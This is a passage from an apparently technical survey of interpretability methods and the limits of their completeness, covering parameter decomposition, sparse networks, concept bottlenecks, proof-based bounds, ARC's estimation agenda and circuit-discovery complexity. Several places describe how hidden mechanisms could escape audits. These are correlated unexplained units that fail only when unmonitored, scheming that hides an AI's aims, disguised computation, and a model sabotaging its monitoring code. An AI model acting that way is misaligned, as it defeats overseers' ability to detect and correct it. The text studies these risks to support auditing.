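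The stricter test can greatly change an explanation. After the text "< u, v", their model gives ">" a probability of 0.547. The smallest set they found that predicts ">" with everything else removed has 14 subcomponents. This set failed completely once an adversary could restore some of the others. For a similar prediction one step earlier in the text, after "u", the graph they pruned with an adversary had 162 subcomponents. The 14-subcomponent graph included some of the main steps, but anyone who used only the easier test would have mistaken it for nearly the whole computation.

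### Results on a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They split all 24 attention and MLP matrices into subcomponents, but not the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back. About 10,000 subcomponents were live, meaning their average importance was above a tiny threshold. An average of 205 were important at each token position.

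The decomposition includes attention, which circuit tracing freezes. In one layer, much of the attention to recent tokens comes from one subcomponent of the query matrix and one of the key matrix, which act together across several heads. Among the query subcomponents the researchers tested, this was the only one whose removal greatly reduced attention to recent tokens.

To see how much of the model the subcomponents capture, the researchers measured the training compute recovered, leaving out $\mathbf{\Delta}$:

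| What remains | Loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important ones, with random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The supposedly unimportant subcomponents are clearly useful together, because removing all of them harms performance more than keeping random amounts of them. Bushnaq and colleagues say they could easily have made the "only important" scores almost perfect by training for them directly. But those scores are open to the same kind of cheating as the lookup table, so higher scores would not have shown that the method captured more of the computation.

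Recovering 8 to 27% for a whole model looks fairly good next to the 10% a GPT-4 autoencoder recovered after replacing activations at just one layer, though the models differ too much for a close comparison. When each method was trained on its usual objective, the new method also reconstructed the model's behavior better than transcoders did for a given number of active parts, but this advantage disappeared when both were trained on the same objective.

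The adversarial results are much worse. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how far the altered model's predictions were from the original's, in KL divergence, as they let the adversary search for longer:

| Search steps | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 320 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence | 0.83 | 1.35 | 3.84 | 25.3 | 40.2 |

A model that gave all 50,277 tokens equal probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8, so by 160 steps the altered model is giving high probability to the wrong tokens. Some combinations of "unimportant" subcomponents can therefore completely change what the model predicts.

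### How much robustness is enough?

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a decomposition should not have to remain accurate under every possible removal of inactive circuits. A network may store more circuits than it has neurons and use only a few at a time, while the inactive ones each add a little noise. Suppose 10,000 inactive circuits each add either $+0.001$ or $-0.001$ at random. Their total is typically about 0.1 in size, which is harmless. An adversary that removes all the negative ones prevents this canceling and leaves a total of about 5. If a decomposition had to withstand such removals, we would have to call thousands of nearly irrelevant circuits important.

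To limit this, the adversary in the evaluation has to use the same removals for a whole batch of text, so it can't fit them to the noise on each input. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest asking which removals someone might realistically make. For instance, if we deleted the subcomponents that matter for biology, we would want the model to behave normally on other subjects, and we would be very unlikely to pick a combination that happened to exploit the noise there.

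That is a sensible standard for editing a model, but it doesn't justify the results above. The adversary had to find one set of removals for 128 passages at once, so its success probably reflects some systematic flaws as well as noise. Bushnaq and colleagues expect that much more robustness is achievable. They also admit that inactive circuits are "somewhat" involved in producing the output, so an explanation that leaves them out is mostly but not completely faithful.

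Another weakness is that the importance estimates come from a network that nobody has explained. Going by its published dimensions, this network has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it describes. The method identifies which parts matter on a given input, but gives no simple rule for when they matter.

Parts can add up to the weights without explaining the network, as the lookup table shows. Bushnaq and colleagues say that their graphs are incomplete explanations because they track how strongly one subcomponent influences another but don't give the function that connects them. One can't calculate the model's output from a graph alone. The missing functions depend largely on how subcomponents interact inside nonlinear units such as neurons, which the researchers have only begun to study.

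The researchers used the decomposition to make one deliberate change, rewriting the output direction of a single subcomponent so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces. The edit worked, but ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same result with fewer side effects. The researchers had also chosen a task that looked easy for their method.

### Networks with fewer connections

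One can train a network with very few connections instead of sorting out the connections in a dense one. Dense networks may contain many interference weights, which the Transformer Circuits Thread, an interpretability research website, describes as interactions that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behavior. According to *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, forcing most weights to zero is a straightforward way to rule these out.

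Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python code, setting all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do the task with everything outside the circuit fixed at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with similar overall performance.

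One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes. An early MLP layer detects the opening mark and records whether it is single or double, and an attention head later finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the string. The two neurons and two attention channels that do this have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and nine of these make up all the connections in the circuit. Because the weights are sparse, we can list every direct connection that the explanation leaves out, and so count part of what remains unexplained.

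The count grows quickly with task complexity. To decide how many brackets should close a list, the model uses six channels with 283 connections to the rest of the network. The description leaves out another 59 neurons and channels with 1,217 connections, but it was still enough to predict a mistake. The circuit measures nesting depth by averaging a signal over the preceding text, so a long list should dilute the signal. The full model did start to fail on long lists, as did dense models of similar ability.

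Gao and colleagues confirmed that their circuits were sufficient and that deleting them badly damaged the model, but acknowledged that the circuits are not fully faithful by the standard of causal scrubbing. Even resampling only the supposedly irrelevant nodes hurt the circuits' performance much more than fixing those nodes at their averages.

They still prefer averages to values copied from a paired prompt, because copying can hide part of a circuit, as in Miller and colleagues' tiny transformer. In one of the Python tasks, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so copying would let a circuit leave out the nodes that carry the name.

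The main drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of the same capability, partly because current chips are designed for dense matrices. Making a model sparser also makes it less capable, though increasing the total number of weights while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both capability and interpretability. Gao and colleagues could not scale beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* still lists training instability and scaling as the main limitations.

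Using sparse models to explain an existing dense model might take less compute. Gao and colleagues trained sparse models alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them. When they changed the sparse model's signal for quotation type and translated the change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to output the other quotation mark. A second test, on ending lines of code, showed a weaker effect. Each bridge is in effect a sparse autoencoder whose latents are the sparse model's activations, so this approach reintroduces reconstruction error.

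### Small circuits that misdescribe a sparse network

A small, readable circuit can still misrepresent the network it came from. Drori tested this in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026) with two-layer models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again usually had smaller circuits, but the pruning procedure could also find circuits for behavior that the models didn't have. In sentences where the natural next word was "she" or "he", it found circuits that predicted "when" if the name was a woman's and "is" if it was a man's. These circuits were more than 95% accurate on this nonsense task and had about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the real task.

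Some nodes also changed roles when the rest of the network was removed. One distinguished questions from statements in the pruned circuit but not in the original model. In another circuit, an attention head spread its attention evenly over the sentence, but in the full model it focused on the name.

The clearest failure involved sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". The two people in the pruning examples always had different genders, so a circuit could choose the pronoun by matching the first person's gender or by taking the opposite of the second person's. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% when both people had the same gender, so it must have relied mostly on the first name. Yet many of the 77 circuits that passed the performance threshold were almost always wrong when the genders were the same.

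Drori concludes that the pruning procedure is at fault and that the results are weak evidence about weight-sparse training itself. Drori also set removed nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to averages. Zeroing gave smaller circuits, but Drori suspects that averages would have been more faithful. In a comment on the post, a researcher who works on parameter decomposition explained that, with enough nodes to choose from, a pruning procedure can remove important ones whose effects happen to cancel, which fits the canceling pair. The commenter recommends letting an adversary decide which of the discarded nodes to put back.

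Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied MLP weights without choosing a task. They set one weight at a time to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when that weight matters. To test a rule on new text, they restored the weight only where the rule applied, and then only where it didn't. If the rule is good, restoring the weight should recover most of the lost performance in the first case and little in the second.

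By their strictest measure, they found reliable rules for 15% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense ones. Sparsity helps a lot, but most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still have no short description. A reliable rule also describes only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

Making one part of a network easier to read can move the difficulty to another part. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, an activation function called SoLU made individual neurons more likely to stand for a single concept, but the normalization step that follows can still let superposition through. An improvement in the part we examine is therefore weak evidence that less of the network's computation is unexplained overall.

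### Training a network to match an abstraction

In interchange intervention training, researchers first choose a causal model to serve as the network's abstraction. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes how they assign each variable in the model to a part of the network, swap the activations of those parts between inputs during training, and penalize the network when its output differs from the causal model's. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025), which uses the method to predict glucose in people with type 1 diabetes, states that a penalty of zero guarantees that the causal model is an abstraction of the network. This guarantee covers only the parts assigned to variables, so the network may still have other paths to the same output.

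Whether training removes such a path depends on the penalty and on what the path does. In the 0.7/0.3 network, a penalty that depends only on the sign of the output is already zero, because every swap succeeds. If the penalty is instead the squared distance between the weighted sum and the predicted $+1$ or $-1$, each swap that puts $u$ and $v$ in conflict has a penalty of $(1-0.4)^2=0.36$. Training would then reduce the weight on $v$ to zero.

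No penalty of this kind would remove a dormant backup that the swaps never activate. Training also can't correct a path that activates only on inputs outside the training data.

Training could add a second penalty for any change in the output when the unmapped parts are swapped between inputs and the mapped parts are held fixed. This would train the network directly for completeness over the tested swaps. But if the abstraction leaves out something the task requires, the network would have to become less accurate to avoid the penalty.

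### Extra information in named variables

Concept bottleneck models are designed to have no unmapped paths from input to output. One part of the model predicts a list of named concepts from an image, such as whether a bird has red wings, and another part predicts the label from those concepts alone. If this worked as intended, the named concepts would account for everything in the image that affects the predicted label.

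The concepts can carry more information than their names suggest, which researchers call leakage. Suppose two species both have red wings, and the model gives "red wings" a probability of 0.91 for one and 0.97 for the other. Both answers are correct, but the second part of the model can use the difference to tell the species apart. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) gives more extreme examples, in which models predict labels accurately from uninformative concepts, and leakage persists even when the concepts are empty.

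*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out that checking the accuracy of the concepts doesn't rule out leakage. It instead trains one classifier on the true concepts and another on the predicted ones, and tests whether the second is more accurate. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) similarly defines leakage as accuracy beyond the best achievable with the true concepts. It also explains why correcting a concept by hand can make the model less accurate. If the model tells two red-winged species apart by their different "red wings" scores, setting both scores to exactly 1 removes that difference.

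One remedy is to round each concept to yes or no before predicting the label, which *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls ad hoc. After rounding, the label prediction can no longer depend on whether a concept scored 0.91 or 0.97, but a model could still encode other information in a few wrong values for a concept. According to *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026), a strict bottleneck can also make label predictions much less accurate. The paper treats any bypass around the concepts as another form of leakage.

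A model can have a low leakage score even if it bypasses its concepts when predicting the label. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) scored leakage in four designs by how much more information their predicted concepts carried about the label than the true concepts did. An ordinary concept bottleneck model scored 0.052, and the worst design scored 0.108. The best scored 0.002, but only because it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts.

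## Bounds on what the unexplained part can do

Even when part of a network is unexplained, we may be able to bound how much it can change the output. If an auditor could show that this part never changes a decision, what it computes would matter much less.

### How an error grows through layers

The simplest limit on the unexplained part's effect depends on how sensitive the later layers are. Suppose a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction differs from the true activation by 0.1, and the rest of the network at most doubles the size of any change. Replacing the activation with the reconstruction then shifts the output by at most 0.2. The factor of 2 is called a Lipschitz constant. If ten layers follow and each has a Lipschitz constant of 2, the constants multiply and the limit becomes $0.1\times2^{10}\approx102$, which is too loose to be useful for a network whose outputs rarely exceed 20.

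Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, prove a general version. They split a network into a first part, which computes an activation, and a second part $g$, which turns the activation into an output. An encoder extracts concepts from the activation, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from them. They then define three errors, each a root mean square over a chosen distribution of inputs. The reconstruction error (RE) compares the rebuilt activation with the true one. The fidelity error (FE) compares the network's output with the output that $g$ gives for the rebuilt activation. The model completeness error (MCE) compares the network's output with the best prediction that any function could make from the concepts. If $L_g$ is the maximum slope of $g$, then

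$$\mathrm{MCE}\le\mathrm{FE}\le L_g\,\mathrm{RE}.$$

The first inequality holds because decoding the concepts and applying $g$ is one way to predict the output from them, so the best way can't be worse.

In tests on ResNet-50, an image classifier, the fidelity error was about a quarter of its limit just before the final layer and about a tenth at an earlier point. Most of the reconstruction error lay in directions that barely affect the output. At the earlier point, errors from different parts of the image also partly canceled each other out. A limit four to ten times too high can still be useful, but Kůr and colleagues could calculate the slope exactly in both places because only a linear layer remained, preceded at the earlier point by an averaging step. For deeper computations, they note that multiplying the slopes of the layers gives a valid limit, though it may be higher than necessary.

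Because the errors are averages, they can also hide rare failures. If the output is wrong by 10 on one input in 10,000 and right on the rest, the root mean square error is only 0.1. Like the closure conditions for complex systems, this kind of completeness concerns prediction, so it can't reveal a redundant path such as the one through $v$ in the 0.7/0.3 network.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

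A tighter limit has to use information about how the later computation works. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses such information to prove lower bounds on a network's accuracy. The researchers trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer had one attention head and no MLP layer, and their average accuracy was 99.92%. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, and copies what it attends to.

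Each proof combines a calculation on the network's weights with a general argument that the result cannot exceed the true accuracy. Gross and colleagues score a proof by its length, measured in arithmetic operations, and by its tightness, the guaranteed accuracy divided by the true accuracy. The brute-force proof, which runs the network on all 16.8 million possible sequences, is perfectly tight and requires no understanding of the network, but it is very long.

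Shorter proofs use the explanation to skip cases, and assume the worst about whatever the explanation omits. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation. It resembles adversarial ablation, but a proof gives an upper bound on the worst-case damage, while an adversary's search gives a lower bound.

One of the 102 proof strategies checks only sequences with at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other). Because attention takes a weighted average, a network that is right on all the relevant sequences of this kind must also be right on a sequence that mixes several smaller numbers. Other strategies avoid having to check every combination of three numbers. The table gives some of the results and the "unexplained dimensions", the free parameters whose values come from observation rather than from the proof's explanation.

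| Proof | Operations | Unexplained dimensions | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 1.1 billion | 99.9% |
| At most three different numbers | 34 million | 16,000 | 95.3% |
| Fewer combinations | 2 million | 8,000 | 70.2% |
| Fewer combinations, separate worst cases | 2 million | 8,000 | 34.9% |

The last two rows differ in how they combine worst cases. Suppose one component adds 3 to the right answer's lead when some number is high and $-3$ when it is low, while another adds $-2$ when the number is high and 4 when it is low. The total is 1 either way, so the answer is always right. Adding the components' separate worst cases gives $-3-2=-5$, which is too low to guarantee the right answer. The better proof first moves the part of the second component that depends on the number into the first component, so both parts use the same value.

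A proof's tightness is also some evidence about the explanation behind it. Several of the shorter proofs treat the head's attention as a single pattern, with more attention going to larger numbers. Proofs of the same length usually gave better guarantees for networks that fitted this pattern more closely. Researchers can compare rival explanations by converting each into a proof. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) did this with a new explanation and earlier ones for the same kind of network, and the new one gave tighter bounds with shorter proofs.

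The main obstacle is bounding the combined effect of small errors that have no known structure. The single-pattern description of attention is very accurate if one first multiplies out the matrices that produce the attention scores. Gross and colleagues also tried simplifying each matrix before multiplying, to save computation. Each simplification introduced a small error, and because they couldn't explain how the errors would combine, their proof had to allow for the worst case. The resulting bound was orders of magnitude larger than the true error, which made the accuracy guarantee useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up.

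Researchers have since extended the method to MLP layers. Nanda and colleagues' account of modular addition did not explain how the MLP layer produces the outputs that the trigonometric algorithm needs. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explains this step as a form of numerical integration and backs the explanation with a formal proof.

People had to write these proofs by hand for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to build one automatically from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that rebuilds the activations of many layers from one set of latents. Let $\varepsilon_{\ell}$ be the limit on the reconstruction error at layer $\ell$, and $K_\ell$ the layer's maximum slope. Let $\delta_\ell$ be the difference between what the layer computes from the reconstructed input and what the crosscoder reconstructs as its output. Then

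$$\varepsilon_\ell = K_\ell\,\varepsilon_{\ell-1}+\delta_\ell.$$

The limit from this method grows in the same way as the earlier one. With slopes of 2 and a new discrepancy of 0.1 at every layer, the limit after ten layers is again about 102. With current crosscoders, the method gives a meaningful limit within a single MLP layer but not for a whole model.

Part of each discrepancy comes from features interacting inside a neuron, so the same paper added a training penalty for such interactions. With this penalty, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron in the middle layer of a 33-million-parameter model trained on children's stories preserved 63% of what the full reconstruction recovered, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder. Tightening the limits this way has a drawback, because a stronger penalty made the full reconstruction much worse.

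### Treating the remainder as noise

Worst-case bounds are loose because unrelated errors rarely all have the same sign. In the earlier example of 10,000 inactive circuits that each add $+0.001$ or $-0.001$, the total typically has a magnitude of about 0.1, but the best bound provable from the sizes of the contributions alone is 10.

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) want to use the typical value instead. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, propose treating quantities as independent until someone points out a connection between them. They leave open whether any general procedure could accept every sensible use of this presumption without also accepting spurious arguments.

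ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes estimates it calls heuristic explanations, and gives the digits of π as an example. Nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits are zeros, but we get that estimate by treating them as random. Unlike a proof, a heuristic explanation can be revised when someone finds more structure. ARC also built one for the network that finds the largest of several numbers, based roughly on the three-number proof. Its estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds were. But unlike a proven lower bound, an estimate can be higher than the true accuracy.

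Another example in the same post shows the effect of missing a connection between two parts of a logic circuit. The circuit has eight inputs and ends in an OR gate. If the gate's two inputs were independent and random, it would output "true" 75% of the time. But it always outputs "true", because one half of the circuit computes the opposite of the other half.

ARC measures the quality of an explanation by its total surprise, which is the number of bits needed to state the explanation plus the bits of surprise that remain once we have it. With no explanation, the circuit's 256 "true" outputs carry 256 bits of surprise. Pointing out the OR gate takes 1 bit and leaves about 106. Describing how the two halves mirror each other takes 23 bits in total and leaves no surprise. So the 106 leftover bits were a sign that the OR-gate explanation was missing something. But this warning depends on having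 seen the surprising outputs, so there is no warning if the missing structure causes a failure that nobody has observed.

The unexplained part of a network can be much more dangerous when its units' contributions are correlated than when they behave like independent noise. Suppose the mapped part favors the right answer by 1.0, and 100 unmapped units each add $+0.03$ or $-0.03$ with equal frequency. If the signs are independent, the units overturn the answer on about one input in 2,300. If all the units always have the same sign, they add a total of $+3$ or $-3$ and overturn the answer on half of all inputs. Studying each unit alone would not distinguish the two cases. The shared sign could depend on something important, such as whether anyone is monitoring the system, which would concentrate the failures where they do the most harm.

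A hidden feature can make an estimate of a rare event's probability far too low. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a catastrophe that requires three conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Treating the conditions as independent gives a probability of $10^{-18}$, which would take about $10^{18}$ samples to estimate by running the system. But if one hidden feature triggers all three conditions, the true probability is $10^{-6}$, a trillion times higher.

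ARC's response is that independence fails for a reason, which someone could point out and add to the estimate. In 2025, ARC turned this idea into a more specific conjecture, the matching sampling principle. Roughly, given a network's weights and a suitable explanation, some algorithm should estimate the network's average output at least as well as random sampling does in the same time. The algorithm must be "mechanistic", which means it can't assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. For example, if the estimate based on an uninformative explanation is 0 and the network outputs 1 on each of 100 tested inputs, the estimate should barely change. The explanation may be as large as the network and just as hard for a person to read.

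ARC's *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (May 2026) presents algorithms that start from statistics of the input distribution and compute the corresponding statistics for each layer in turn, up to the output. For wide networks, these estimates are more accurate than those from sampling, and they don't require running the network. However, the networks have random weights. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes the result as part of the "base case" for ARC's larger goal of doing the same for any trained network.

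Trained networks have been harder. ARC's *Low probability estimation* tested ways to estimate the probability of rare outputs from transformers with one to four layers. Methods that used the model's internals did better than simple sampling but worse than sophisticated sampling methods that ignored the internals. ARC's *AlgZoo* collects models with fewer than 1,500 parameters that still lack an explanation. An ARC researcher wrote in 2026 that the group did not fully understand even one nontrivial case of finding structure and using it to improve an estimate.

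In *Returning to ARC*, a 2026 post, ARC's executive director gives the program about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI that is broadly better than people makes the group's own work obsolete. The director thinks it very likely that every computation has a good explanation, but less than 50% likely that finding such explanations is practical for networks. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* argues that a useful explanation has to cover scheming, in which an AI system hides its real aims, even if scheming makes no difference to performance in training, without also covering everything else that makes no difference. This is hard for any method that treats unexplained computation as noise by default. In a later comment, someone who had returned to ARC claims that the group now has much clearer answers to most such questions.

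### Certificates from random tests

If we only want to know how often an abstraction's predictions fail, we can estimate the rate from random tests and calculate how far off the estimate could be. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) applies this to experiments such as interchange interventions and activation patching. The experimenter chooses a distribution of inputs, a distribution of interventions and a score between 0 and 1. The resulting certificate bounds the average score over those two distributions.

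For a number of tests $n$ fixed in advance, the true average lies within $\epsilon$ of the measured one with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

$$n\ge\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\epsilon^2}.$$

Keeping the error to at most 5 percentage points with 95% confidence therefore takes 738 tests. This formula doesn't hold if researchers keep checking the results and stop when they look good, as happens in many experiments. Asiaee uses confidence sequences, which remain valid however often researchers check the results. A version that adapts to how much the scores vary needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests than the simplest version. With this method, researchers can also concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail, if they reweight the results to match the original distribution.

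The choice of interventions can greatly change the result. Asiaee reduced a 512-unit layer of a digit-recognition network to 256 units by keeping those whose activations varied most. When each unit's value had a 10% chance of being replaced with its value from another image, the reduced network agreed with the original about 99% of the time, and 64 tests were enough to certify agreement of at least 90%. When the chance was 50%, the same two networks agreed only about 69% of the time. A certificate is therefore of little use without its intervention distribution.

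A certificate can also be correct without revealing backup components. In GPT-2 small, Asiaee corrupted the prompts for the two-name task and restored only the three name movers to their normal values. This recovered about 96% of the preference for the right name, and 110 tests were enough to certify a recovery of at least 90%. Yet removing the same three heads barely reduces that preference, because other heads, including the backups that Wang and colleagues identified, compensate for most of the loss. More restoration tests would not reveal that the three heads are nearly unnecessary.

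These certificates also don't cover the worst case. If 3,000 random tests all succeed, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000. To be as confident that it is below one in a million, we would need about 3 million successes in a row. Random interventions exposed most of the void certificates for the bypass networks, but they would give the abstraction of the 0.7/0.3 network a perfect certificate, however small the failure rate we asked for. Asiaee says explicitly that the method reliably estimates a chosen quantity but can't establish that the abstraction captures the causal structure of interest.

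### Searches with no efficient general solution

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) analyzes whether an algorithm can find the smallest adequate circuit, or confirm that nothing outside a circuit matters, without trying every possibility. It covers many versions of this problem for multilayer perceptrons, treating each neuron as a possible part of a circuit. An algorithm counts as efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

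| Task | For one input | For all possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Find a circuit of at most $k$ neurons that gives the network's output by itself | NP-complete | Harder still ($\Sigma_2^p$-complete) |
| Find at most $k$ neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Check that removing any $k$ or fewer neurons from a set $H$ leaves the output unchanged | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
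| Find at most $k$ neurons that include part of every sufficient circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Find a sufficient circuit and one neuron that it can't do without | Efficient | Unknown |

An efficient algorithm for any of the first four tasks would prove that P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt. It would also give efficient solutions to a huge range of other problems that researchers have failed to solve efficiently after decades of trying.

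The third task is the closest to a completeness check. If $H$ contains 1,000 neurons, there are about 8 trillion ways to remove exactly five. If it contains 20, there are only about a million subsets in total, and a computer can test them all. Adolfi and colleagues show that this check is manageable whenever $H$ is small. An auditor who suspects a few components could therefore test every combination of them, but could not do the same for everything outside a circuit.

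The last task is easy because it requires much less. We can remove neurons one at a time until the output changes, then put the last one back. The remaining neurons are sufficient to produce the output, and at least one of them can't be removed without changing it, though many of the others may be unnecessary. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that common circuit searches solve something like this easier task, which would explain why the circuits they find often look good but are neither minimal nor reliable on new inputs.

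If P differs from NP, no efficient algorithm can solve any of the first four tasks correctly on every network. Finding sufficient circuits remains hard even when the network is shallow or the circuit only has to be close to the smallest. But these are worst-case results, and the networks people train might be easier. Several of the one-input tasks can also be translated into logic problems that existing software often solves well in practice. Adolfi and colleagues think the experimental evidence so far suggests that trained networks aren't easy, although the failures of current search methods can't show that better ones are impossible.

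A researcher at ARC explains that, under widely believed cryptographic assumptions, someone could disguise a network's computation so well that no efficient inspection of the finished weights would reveal anything beyond its input-output behavior. ARC therefore plans to monitor training and record the network's structure as it forms.

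## Whether an alignment target can require completeness

An alignment target needs a guarantee about the whole network only if it requires something to be absent from the network. For example, a target for the clinic's scheduling assistant might be that it has an internal variable for the operator's goal and that this variable affects the schedule. An auditor can establish this by finding the variable and testing it. If the target is instead that no information about which patients are likely to complain affects the schedule, the auditor has to rule out every part of the network that could carry such information.

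### Presence, absence and control

Let $p$ be any part of the network, and let $K(p)$ mean that $p$ has the property in question. The two kinds of target are

$$\text{presence: }\exists p\;K(p),\qquad\text{absence: }\forall p\;\neg K(p).$$

One example proves a presence claim, but an absence claim remains unproven while any part of the network is unexamined. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, makes a similar distinction in *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (2022). Best-case transparency means being able to answer questions about a chosen piece of a model, such as what one attention head does. Worst-case transparency means being able to tell whether something exists anywhere in the model. This includes combinations of parts because, as Hubinger notes, deception could lie in the interactions between parts that researchers understand individually. Even a network with 20 parts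 has more than a million possible combinations.

The claim that a mechanism controls an action falls between the two. "The goal variable and the day's bookings control the schedule" means that once we fix both, nothing else in the network can change the schedule. This is the completeness condition with the schedule as the outcome. It restricts how the rest of the network can affect the schedule, but not what else the network computes. The claim would still be true if the assistant represented which patients are likely to complain and used this to choose the tone of its reminders.

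A writer can easily state one of these targets while meaning another. The clinic's original target required the assistant to choose schedules "through" a variable for the stated goal. This could mean that one such route is enough, which is a presence claim that an assistant with a second, hidden route would meet, or that every route must pass through the variable, which is a claim about control.

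A claim that a network contains a particular variable can also be wrong. An article on the Transformer Circuits Thread describes an image classifier in which one layer detects snouts, fur and eyes just before another detects dog heads. A simple classifier trained on the earlier layer would predict dog heads very accurately, so a researcher could easily conclude that the layer already has a variable for them. Researchers can correct this kind of mistake with interventions, without explaining the rest of the network.

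Claiming that something is absent requires defining it, and deception is harder to define than a patient's likelihood of complaining. Deception involves a system's beliefs and intentions, whereas a circuit describes its algorithm. *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* argues that someone has to connect these two levels of description first. Otherwise, an auditor could have a full list of circuits and still not know which of them count as deceptive.

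Google DeepMind's interpretability team avoids claiming that something is absent from a model, preferring "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration". If a model introduced a security flaw into the code that monitors it, the team could try to determine whether the model was scheming or confused in that case without showing that it never schemes. This approach is sensible for investigating an incident, but it can't show that a model meets a target that forbids scheming altogether.

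### Four possible requirements

A target that does need to limit the remainder could do so in at least four ways:

| Requirement | What it would mean for the clinic |
|---|---|
| Full completeness | With the abstraction's variables fixed, nothing else in the network changes any output. |
| Completeness for one class of outcomes | With those variables fixed, nothing else changes which patient gets which appointment. |
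| A cap on the remainder's effect | With those variables fixed, everything else can change a schedule's score by at most a stated amount. |
| Replacement | The clinic runs the abstraction as a program and switches the network off. |

Full completeness is an extremely demanding requirement for an abstraction of a language model. The model outputs a probability for every possible next token, so the abstraction would have to cover everything the model has learned about spelling, geography and other subjects, wherever that learning affects a probability. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, some researchers define mechanistic interpretability similarly, as explanation by a complete causal pathway from inputs to outputs.

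AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* objects that no account of a model can be both detailed and short enough for a person to grasp. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while a paragraph takes up less than a kilobyte, a billion times less. The article argues that if a paragraph could describe the model, we might not have needed such a large one. This is a strong objection to a complete account that a person could hold in mind, but a weaker one to a very long account that only a computer checks.

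Completeness for one class of outcomes lets the abstraction leave out much more. If $A$ sorts outputs by the outcome we care about, such as which patient gets which appointment, the condition becomes

$$A\left(Y(m,r)\right)=A\left(Y(m,r')\right)$$

for all permitted states $r$ and $r'$ of the rest of the network. Two outputs with the same appointments but different wording now count as equal. The difficulty is that $A$ has to include indirect routes to the same outcome. If the assistant can persuade a receptionist to move an appointment by phrasing a message in a certain way, then its wording also affects who is seen when.

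### What a cap has to specify

A cap permits the rest of the network some influence and limits how much. To test it, we measure how far a change of input moves the outcome, then make the same change again with the mapped variable held fixed. The 0.7/0.3 network gives convenient numbers if we take half of its weighted sum as the outcome. When the input changes from $-1$ to $+1$, the total effect is

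$$\frac{(0.7+0.3)-(-0.7-0.3)}{2}=1.0.$$

If we hold $u$ at $-1$, only $v$ changes, and the remaining effect is

$$\frac{(-0.7+0.3)-(-0.7-0.3)}{2}=0.3.$$

This is six times a cap of 0.05, even though the abstraction predicts the sign correctly after every swap. Developers could retrain the network until the weight on $v$ is no more than 0.05. They could also add $v$ to the abstraction, which would bring the remainder to zero without changing the network. The target would then have to specify whether $v$ is an acceptable influence on the action.

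The remaining effect can depend on the value at which we hold the mapped variable. Suppose a mapped variable $u$ and another variable $v$ feed an OR gate, and both change from 1 to 0. The remaining effect is zero with $u$ held at 1, but 1.0 with $u$ held at 0. A cap on this effect therefore has to apply at every permitted value of the mapped variables, as the completeness condition does.

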